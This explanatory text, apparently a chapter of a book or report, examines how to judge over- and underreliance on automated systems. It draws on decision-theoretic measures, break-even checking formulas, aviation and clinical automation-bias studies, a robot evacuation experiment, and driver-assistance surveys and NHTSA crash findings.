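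Suppose a person and an AI system disagree about 100 cases with two options each. The AI is right in 65 and the person in the other 35, but the person has no way to tell which cases are which. If they follow the AI in 80 cases chosen at random, they get 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 59 right on average. Always following it would give 65, so they rely on it too little. Yet by the usual count they would be classed as overreliant, because on average they wrongly accept the AI's answer in 28 cases and wrongly reject it in only 13. If they responded by following the AI in only 50 random cases, their average would fall to 50 right.

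Guo and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They use these quantities:

- The **reliance level** is the switch rate from earlier, meaning how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree.
- The **rational baseline** is the expected score from always following the AI or always following the person's own answer, whichever is better.
- The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of someone who sees each case and both answers, and always picks the answer with the better prospects. This ideal user's reliance level is the appropriate one. Anyone above it overrelies, and anyone below it underrelies.
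- The **constrained benchmark** is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, but in the most suitable cases.

They then split the person's shortfall in two:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − person's score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

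Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, an ideal user can do no better than follow the AI every time, so the baseline and the benchmark are both 65. The formulas would then divide by zero, but we can still report the losses as numbers of answers. The reliance loss is six answers and the discrimination loss is zero.

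Now suppose the cases are pictures, 50 sharp and 50 blurry, and the AI is right about 45 of the sharp ones and 20 of the blurry ones. An ideal user follows the AI on the sharp pictures and trusts their own answer on the blurry ones, getting 45 + 30 = 75 right. The person still follows the AI on 80 pictures chosen at random.

| | Nothing distinguishes the cases | Sharpness distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
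| Person's reliance level | 80% | 80% |
| Appropriate reliance level | 100% | 50% |
| Rational baseline | 65 | 65 |
| Rational benchmark | 65 | 75 |
| Constrained benchmark | 59 | 69 |
| Person's score | 59 | 59 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 6 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 0 | 10 |

The person behaves identically in both versions, so the usual count gives 28 wrong acceptances and 13 wrong rejections each time. But they rely on the AI too little in the first version and too much in the second. In the second, following the AI less often would help, but choosing the right cases in which to follow it would help more.

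Like RAIR and RSR, these measures require knowing what people would have answered alone. They also work only when the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so they don't suit numerical estimates, where people can settle on a number in between.

### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with various forms of AI help. All five groups that saw the AI's answers would have done better by always following them. Even an ideal user would have done only slightly better than that, because people's own judgments added little. An experiment like this can hardly show people and AI doing better together than either does alone.

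The group that knew the AI's accuracy and the group that saw important words highlighted had similar reliance losses, but the first group had a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising because a single accuracy figure does not show which answers are wrong.

Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations of its answers did not clearly improve results further. The original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than an ideal user would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so a general warning to trust it less would not have solved the main problem.

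In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is the least secure of the three results, because an appendix that repeats the analysis with another method seems to describe the opposite difference in reliance loss.

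The sizes of the losses are uncertain in all three. When almost every case is unique, a benchmark calculated from the experiment's own results can be based on an ideal user who knows how chance events turned out. This sets the benchmark too high and makes people's decisions look worse than they were. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses after grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

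*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the missed opportunity differently, by how much useful information decisions contain. In one experiment, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's decisions captured about 15% when they couldn't see those predictions and only 30% when they could.

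### When is a check worth its cost?

So far, the user has had to choose between two answers. In practice, they can often check the machine's answer, at the price of some time or money. Suppose a check costs *c* and finds and fixes every error, while an unfixed error costs *L*. If the system's accuracy is *a*, the expected costs per answer are

with a check: *c*

without a check: (1 − *a*) × *L*.

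Skipping the check is cheaper when (1 − *a*) × *L* < *c*, or

*a* > 1 − *c* / *L*.

Using a system unchecked is reasonable when its accuracy is above the break-even point, which is 1 − (time to check an answer / time wasted by an error). If a check takes two minutes and an error wastes 40, the break-even accuracy is 1 − 2/40 = 95%. If an error wastes only ten minutes, it is 80%. A system that is right 90% of the time is therefore accurate enough to use unchecked in the second situation but not in the first. If a check takes more time than an error would waste, it is never worth making.

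This formula should use the accuracy for the case at hand, as far as the user can tell. The address-reading program from earlier correctly read 48 of 50 neat addresses and 32 of 50 messy ones. The table shows the total time in minutes for all 100 addresses.

| | Error costs 10 minutes | Error costs 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 200 | 800 |
| Check everything | 200 | 200 |
| Check only the messy addresses | 120 | 180 |

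When each error wastes ten minutes, someone who knows only that the system is 80% accurate overall has no reason to prefer checking every address to checking none, but someone who can tell which addresses are risky saves 80 minutes.

The formula also has to be applied to the right unit of work. An AI agent that gets each step of a task right 98% of the time seems to pass a 95% threshold, but if the task has 30 steps and the errors are independent, it gets all of them right only 55% of the time. An early error can also spoil the steps after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks during such tasks to minimize total time. In an experiment with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end.

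Reversing the calculation shows how much harm an error can do before a tool stops being worth using. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does this for the consulting task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 0.245 more errors, so the tool was worth using only if an error did less harm than losing 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47, minutes of work. An error in a client's business decision would probably do far more harm than that.

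People may already make rough calculations of this kind. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that overreliance is a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. That would fit Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more wrong advice when they received rewards and feedback.

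### When checks miss errors

Real checks are imperfect. If a check catches only a share *s* of the errors, it saves less, and the break-even accuracy becomes

1 − *c* / (*s* × *L*).

With a two-minute check, a 40-minute error and *s* = 0.5, the accuracy below which checking saves time falls from 95% to 90%. It falls because the check misses half the errors, not because the system is safer. At 90% accuracy, each answer takes up four minutes of the user's time on average with or without the check, compared with two minutes if the check were perfect. A user who could do the task correctly by hand in three minutes would be better off not using the system. The benefit of checking may be smaller still, because fixing an error takes time and a check can wrongly reject good answers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the benefit may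 also shrink as systems improve.

Workers with nearly equal skill may reasonably behave very differently, because checking well is worth much more than checking badly. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a tiny difference in the ability to find errors can switch a worker from doing a task by hand to delegating it, or from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked. An employer who sees checking suddenly stop might blame complacency, even though the worker is unbiased and knows exactly how good the AI is.

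Lijo's model lets users choose how long to search for errors. In its main example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, and missing one loses the user 600 minutes. The break-even accuracy, above which checking isn't worth the time, is then about 99.15%. Below that, a user who knows the system's accuracy and searches for the ideal length of time misses errors in about 0.85% of answers, however accurate the system is. A better system therefore makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is good enough to use unchecked. The rate of missed errors stays constant because the model assumes that each further minute of searching is equally likely to reveal a remaining error. Under other assumptions, it changes somewhat as the system improves.

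In the same example, trusting a system too much is worse than trusting it too little. If the system is right less than about 91% of the time, a user who underestimates its error rate tenfold spends about 12 minutes less on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because more errors get through. A user who overestimates it tenfold loses only seven minutes. This difference is a reason for caution when the system's accuracy is uncertain and errors have serious consequences.

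Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial summaries that another AI had supposedly drafted. Its instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so skipping the check made sense only if more than 95.5% of drafts were right. In one condition, the drafts were right 70% of the time, but the instructions claimed 97%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when it knew the true accuracy. By the instructions' figures, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 to missed errors. Skipping the check was correct given the claimed accuracy, so the loss came from a false belief rather than a bad decision. The experiment is not evidence about how people behave.

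### When errors have unequal costs

The simplest formula treats all errors alike, but missing a disease and treating a healthy person are very different mistakes. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe how doctors can take this into account. If *H* is the harm of treating someone who is healthy, and *B* is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness exceeds

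*H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 5%. A doctor who follows a program's advice to treat at a 10% probability will treat nine healthy people for every sick one, and will still be right to follow it. Judged only by the number of errors, the doctor would seem extremely overreliant on the program.

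An imperfect test is worth using only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. For stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, one study put the treatment threshold, the probability of tuberculosis above which treatment is justified, at 79.6%. A common laboratory test was worth using only if the probability was between 8.2% and 97%. Below that range, treatment would not be justified even after a positive result, and above it, treatment would be justified even after a negative one. For unstable patients, for whom delay is more dangerous, the treatment threshold was only 3.4%.

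The same structure applies to chatbots. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that quickly scores how likely each answer is to be right, then accepts it, rejects it or sends it for a thorough check. If the scores are well calibrated, the best policy is to accept answers above one threshold, reject those below another, and check the rest. If a check takes two minutes, accepting a wrong answer loses 40 minutes and rejecting a right one loses ten, the thresholds are 95% and 20%. The scores also have to differ between right and wrong answers, unlike Anna's estimate of 80% for every address.

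These calculations require people to agree on how bad each outcome is. de Rooij and colleagues found that calculated treatment thresholds for one form of tuberculosis were about 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The doctors may have combined the numbers badly. They may also have considered harm from their own treatment worse than equal harm from untreated disease, in which case the calculation left out something they cared about.

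The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one harmed by an error. Suppose a missed error loses a worker ten minutes and their employer 40, while a check loses either of them two. The worker will want to skip checks when the system is more than 80% accurate, but the employer only when it is more than 95% accurate. At 90%, the employer will consider skipping checks overreliance, while the worker will consider it a sensible use of time. Both can have accurate expectations of the system, so better information about its accuracy would not settle the disagreement. Huang and colleagues show more generally that, because of such differences, AI can reduce a worker's value to an employer even when the worker acts rationally and completes more tasks correctly.

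### Can users know enough?

An ideal user knows how often the system is right in each kind of case and how serious each mistake would be, but participants in experiments often don't. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of decisions with AI advice. Researchers in 39 of the studies concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only ten of those 39 studies gave any group of participants enough information to work out the best decision.

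Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants learn that an AI's predictions are right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. If 10% of flights are delayed and the AI is equally accurate for delayed and punctual ones, then among 100 flights, it will correctly predict eight delays and wrongly predict 18, so only 31% of the delays it predicts will happen. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% will. A participant who doesn't know how often flights are delayed can't tell whether to believe a predicted delay, and researchers who do know should not call the wrong choice a bias.

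This also limits what Guo and colleagues' measures can show. Their benchmark comes from results that researchers collected and participants may never have seen. In the example with 100 disagreements, someone who doesn't know that the AI is right in 65 of them has no particular reason to follow it every time. That person's six-answer loss shows how much they could gain from better information, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

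Users can learn a system's accuracy by checking its answers, but this takes many checks. To be 95% confident that a system is right at least 95% of the time, a user needs to see about 59 correct answers in a row. For 80% accuracy, they need 14, and for the break-even accuracy of 99.15% in Lijo's example with expensive errors, they need 352. The answers must also be typical of the ones the user will later accept, and all from the same version of the system. Even a system that is right 97% of the time would get 59 in a row right only about one time in six. Most users will therefore have to decide whether to follow a system before they have good evidence, and someone who keeps checking when it is no longer necessary may just be waiting for that evidence.

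Systems can help users decide when to follow them by showing which answers are doubtful. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four language models on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the models cited their sources and stated their confidence, the figure was 49%, and the remaining errors stayed below the limit in 17 of 20 tests on new cases. Without stated confidence, it was 100%, because the reviewer had no basis for choosing what to skip. Reviewing everything is too strict as general advice, though. When the models copied fixed details such as fees from fund documents, every answer in the test was right. If further checks confirmed such a record, a user could reasonably stop checking that task, even without stated confidence for each answer.

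## What happens when people supervise a machine that rarely fails?

An office worker can stop checking a program once its record is good enough, but a pilot has to keep watching an autopilot because a single missed failure may kill people. More reliable machines make this job harder in one respect, because operators get less practice at recognizing failures. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator who works 2,000 hours a year sees only about two failures.

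Attention is also hard to sustain when nothing happens. According to UC Santa Barbara, the psychologists Casner and Schooler asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a simulated routine flight while automation navigated and steered. Long stretches of watching tired the pilots. Interruptions relieved the monotony but also caused lapses, and the pilots' minds sometimes wandered even when they were neither tired nor interrupted.

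Uneventful hours also change what a supervisor believes. A hundred checks that find no fault are evidence that faults are rare. But a supervisor who has stopped checking gains no such evidence, because they can't tell an hour with a harmless fault they missed from an hour without a fault.

### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency affects performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share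 alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was, so the missed failures came from how they divided their attention between tasks. The main contrast was between constant and changing reliability, not between high and low, so people may stop watching a machine closely even when it isn't highly reliable.

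Real supervisors may see only one failure in a long period. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* reproduced this condition with one failure in a 30-minute session. When participants had other tasks, more of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. The same was true of a simple watching task, so competition from other tasks can't be the whole explanation. People may have come to expect that nothing would happen, or they may have been tired. Those who monitored a more complex display and had nothing else to do performed equally well whether the failure came early or late.

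Experience does not seem to eliminate complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports it among both novices and experts, and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome it.

### Missed events and false prompts

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of 500 seconds. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone.

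Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, it announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a false prompt for six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. The aided students also followed 65% of the false prompts, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly. For unannounced events, any button press counted, even a wrong one, because it showed that the student had noticed something.

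| Events | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 not announced | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a false prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped its users on about 11 events and made them do worse on about six, so they did better overall. In an aircraft, the aid could still do more harm than good if the six were more serious than the 11.

The students in this classic demonstration of automation bias did not expect too much of the aid. It announced 94% of events, and they estimated afterward that it had announced 81%.

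Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports Skitka's explanations. People like to save effort, and they work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer. They may also treat the computer as an authority. These explanations mostly do not require people to overestimate the machine's accuracy. The questionnaire results fit the idea of shared work, since students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 and 0.66).

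The link between errors and estimates of the aid's accuracy is less clear. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but according to her text, those who thought it most reliable made the fewest. Even if the table is right, students who caught more of the aid's failures would naturally have counted more of them. Asking about beliefs before the task helps with this problem. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports, and some of them answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week beforehand.

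In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no clear difference between pairs and people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt also had no clear effect. Teaching students about both types of error reduced the number of false prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but not the number of events they missed.

### Pilots and clinicians

Professionals have more knowledge and more at stake than students, but they can make the same mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, even though they later said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may play a part, because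 pilots who have not followed events closely may suspect that they missed something before they suspect the computer.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 1,000 scans, that would mean 36 errors instead of 128. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors, or nearly 18 of the 36, to automation bias. Preventing all of these would be valuable, but a remedy that made clinicians ignore the AI would result in 92 more errors overall. The researchers instead adjusted the AI so that it had fewer opportunities to mislead clinicians.

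In a 2026 study of Army aviators by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, neither general trust in automation nor trust during the task clearly predicted how much the aviators used it. They were more likely to delegate fast-changing tasks, such as tracking, and complied with the automation more when their workload was higher. These results suggest that researchers who see heavy reliance should look at workload before blaming trust, although the study does not show that the aviators complied with bad advice.

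Alberdi (2009) argues that terms like "over-reliance" can encourage organizations to respond to errors with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For example, retraining hospital staff to be more skeptical will achieve little if they missed an error because they had too many patients.

### The robot in the staged fire

Skitka's students had been warned about their aid, but some people will follow a machine they have just watched fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead participants one at a time to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly, in some runs entering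 the wrong room and circling twice.

While each participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had entered through, and all 26 followed it.

The researchers then tested 16 other people with more obvious robot failures. R&D World's totals for all 42 participants imply that 11 of these 16 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, some followed it even though a researcher had told them earlier that it was "broken again." A few followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

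Most participants said afterward that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. Believing that it knew more may have been an inflated expectation of the robot, but trusting how it was programmed is closer to trusting the people responsible for it, which is reasonable when researchers in a university building have just asked you to follow their robot.

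The researchers had other explanations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. In any of these cases, they could have followed it without expecting it to be right.

Participants could have gone back the way they came in, but the smoke was in that hallway, so a stranger to the building could reasonably have thought the fire was there too. In the main experiment the robot also pointed to a real exit, and its earlier detour was only weak evidence that it did not know where the exits were. The dark room is much better evidence of overtrust, but few people faced that choice.

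Compliance can reveal little about trust, as another robot experiment shows. The column in Communications of the ACM describes a study in which Booth and colleagues had a robot ask people to let it through the locked door of a dormitory. Fifteen people suspected that it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

Trust also depends on the setting. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that time pressure led participants to see the robot in the smoke as an authority figure. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used a virtual maze to study how a robot's performance, the risk and people's motivation affect the decision to follow it. In the simulations described in *Modeling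 Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed the crowd instead of the robot when the two headed for different exits.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by the same research group, acknowledges that the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency, and the robot's human-like features remain speculative. A useful comparison would replace the robot with a human guide or a plain arrow. If nearly everyone followed the arrow too, the result would provide little evidence about robots.

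### How often should a supervisor look?

In 2000 the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way their field inferred complacency from missed failures. A supervisor with several instruments cannot watch them all at once, so even an ideal supervisor will miss some failures. A miss is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than the best strategy requires, so researchers need to work out that strategy first.

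In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so looking at the gauges every ten seconds would have caught every such event. That is 400 glances over the eight flights. If we assume for simplicity that all 100 events were gauge events, someone without the aid would have found something to do on one glance in four, while someone with it would have found an event it had not announced on only six glances in 400, or about one in 67.

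As with break-even accuracy, a glance is worthwhile if its average benefit outweighs its drawbacks. Without the aid, this is true if missing an event is worse than making four glances. With the aid, missing an event has to be worse than making 67. The experiment did not specify how bad a missed event was, so the students with the aid may have been right to concentrate on steering. Their 41% miss rate shows that the aid changed their behavior, but it does not prove complacency. Their behavior is harder to defend given their own estimates, though. They thought the aid failed to announce 19% of events, and if that had been true, they would have found something in one glance out of 21.

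The false prompts are better evidence of a mistake. Each prompt told students exactly when and where to look. About one in 16 was false, so checking made sense if avoiding a wrong response was worth more than 16 glances at the gauges. The students thought 18% of prompts were wrong, which lowers the threshold to between five and six glances. They also knew the gauges were always right. Yet they followed 65% of the false prompts, which is hard to explain unless they cared very little about the result or did not think to check.

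Given this objection, people in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues may have looked too rarely when the automation's reliability was constant, or they may have looked too often when it changed and neglected their other tasks. Detection rates alone can't show which happened, because they measure only the benefit of looking and not its effect on the other tasks.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses such questions by calculating the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This can happen because a gauge that turns red stays red for ten seconds, so if checking the gauges is worthwhile at all, the best interval between checks is ten seconds.

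Comparing the model with data from an earlier experiment showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, which supports the charge of complacency. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they got used to the automation. They may have started with a poor strategy and gradually improved it.

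The robot experiment needs a different standard because each participant made only one choice, so there was no checking rate to measure. The better choice depended on whether the robot's exit or the marked one was more likely to be safe, given what a participant could know in the smoke.

### What eye tracking adds

Moray and Inagaki's standard concerns how often people look. Researchers can measure this directly with an eye tracker or by counting how often people open a display, but they can only infer it from a detection rate. Someone who glances at the gauges every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least ten, will catch 10 / *T* of the ten-second events. The 59% that Skitka's students caught with the aid would correspond to a glance about every 17 seconds. But the students could also have looked every ten seconds and failed to register much of what they saw. Researchers can distinguish these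 cases with an eye tracker, and the two call for different remedies.

The same problem arises with false prompts. Skitka distinguishes between people who never look at the other instruments and people who look but give the computer's advice more weight, though both groups press the same wrong button.

Checking frequency also provides far more data than missed events do. Each student in Skitka's experiment had only six chances to miss an unannounced event. If every student had the same 40% chance of missing each one, about 23% of them would miss at most one and about 18% would miss four or more, so some would look careful and others careless by luck. Someone who glances at the gauges every 17 seconds would do so about 235 times over the same flights. Researchers can also record glances before anything has gone wrong, which is especially useful when failures are rare.

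Counting glances is an imperfect way to measure attention, because a person can look straight at a gauge while thinking about something else, or notice a red light without looking at it. An average can also hide a long gap, since 20 glances in the first minute and none in the next four give the same average as four glances a minute. Without a best rate for comparison, a low number of glances is no better proof of overtrust than a missed failure is. Glances on real roads are even harder to interpret, because the hazards keep changing.

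## How can overtrust be detected in everyday use?

On a public road or in a law office, automated systems fail without warning and usually nobody is watching, whereas in an experiment researchers choose when the system fails and can observe what people do next. To detect overtrust in everyday use, researchers therefore have to rely on users' own accounts, camera and computer records, accident reports, or errors that an employer plants on purpose.

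| Evidence | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User surveys | What people believe, or say they do | What they actually do |
| Recordings of ordinary use | Where people look, where their hands are, when they take over | Why they do it |
| Incident reports | Cases in which using a machine ended badly | All the uses that ended well |
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that people accept | How often the machine makes such errors by itself |

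### What regular users say

The IIHS survey of system names mostly reached people who had never driven with a Level 2 system. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of around 600 owners who routinely used one, about 200 for each of three systems. None of these systems can replace a driver, yet 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving. With samples of this size, chance could easily move the two higher figures by about seven points, which is far too little to explain the gap between them and the ProPILOT Assist figure.

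These owners had chosen their cars, though, and someone who wants a car that drives itself may buy a Tesla for that reason. The groups also differed in sex and age. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were split about evenly between men and women. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed to the differences, and mentions commercials in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song. That is plausible, but the survey can't separate the effect of a car from the kind of person who buys it.

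The owners had also chosen to keep using the system. Suppose 300 of 1,000 owners use it regularly, and 42% of them treat the car as self-driving, compared with 5% of the other 700. Then only about 16% of all owners treat the car as self-driving. The 42% probably matters more for road safety, because regular users drive most of the miles with the system on.

Drivers who say they are comfortable treating their car as self-driving may not be overestimating what it can do. A Super Cruise user might say this even if she still watches the road and only takes her hands off the wheel, which the system allows. IIHS also asked drivers which activities they thought were safe with the system off and which were safe with it on. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that the system made an unsafe activity safe, and ProPILOT Assist users were the least likely. Comparing each driver's two answers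 is a better measure because someone who thinks texting is always safe isn't counted as overtrusting the car. But some Super Cruise users' answers may have been correct, since the system does make it acceptable to let go of the wheel.

Users' reports of their own behavior are less dependable. Around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had switched off and would not restart, which happens in both systems when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. Some had confused this lockout with a brief suspension. Many ProPILOT Assist users said they had never received a reminder to pay attention. They may have been attentive, or their cars may have failed to detect when they weren't.

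Surveys are most informative about overtrust when their questions have answers that researchers can check. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), 1,260 regular users of four manufacturers' systems watched a driver steer gently from one side of the lane to the other, then said how their own car would respond. In IIHS's tests, the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping with the steering, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stopped. Owners of each system tended to think it would keep helping, so many Tesla and General Motors owners expected help that their cars would not give.

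GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a study in which between 27% and 79% of consumers misunderstood the limits of crash avoidance technologies in their vehicles, depending on the technology. A single question about the car as a whole would miss this variation.

The 2024 survey also shows that researchers can't simply infer behavior from beliefs. Owners had similar ideas about how their systems worked but gave different answers about passing a weaving trailer. Those whose cars actually allowed shared steering were 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to steer when they would have to keep reactivating the system. If she is right, some drivers leave the steering to the car because taking over is a nuisance, even if they don't trust the system much. However, respondents watched a video and said what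 they would do, and they might act differently in traffic.

### What recordings of drivers show

Cameras in the car can replace drivers' accounts of where they look and what they do with their hands. Researchers at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 20 volunteers for about a month. At the end of the month, drivers using a system that kept the car in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. IIHS reports that in two later studies, drivers did not always pay attention even when the car monitored them and reminded them to.

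The change over a month may not all be growing overtrust. Weeks of good steering may justify some relaxation, but a driver who texts is also relying on the car to react to a stopped truck, which those weeks hardly test. Volunteers may also have driven more carefully in the first week because of the camera and then gotten used to it. If so, part of the change would have appeared even if their view of the car had stayed the same.

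Recordings of people driving with the system on are best compared with recordings of the same drivers on similar roads with it off, because people also look at their phones when they drive unaided. This comparison shows how much the system changes a driver's behavior, but not whether the driver expects too much of it. To find that out, researchers could ask the people they film what they think the car would do in particular situations, and compare the answers with tests of the car.

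### What NHTSA concluded about Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations of the system and its true capabilities. According to the report, this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Regulators rarely name inflated expectations so directly as a cause. The investigators inferred drivers' expectations from crash records, tests of cars, a comparison with other manufacturers' systems and published research.

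They reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
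- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road and left the roadway.
- In 111, the driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the roadway.

In 109 of the frontal crashes covered in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. In the 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the impact or not at all.

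Many of these drivers were clearly not watching the road, but the records don't show whether they expected the car to brake or looked away despite understanding its limits, as the Ford driver in San Antonio apparently did.

The cars' own checks did not reliably show whether drivers were paying attention. Drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so a manufacturer using these requirements alone would have counted them as attentive.

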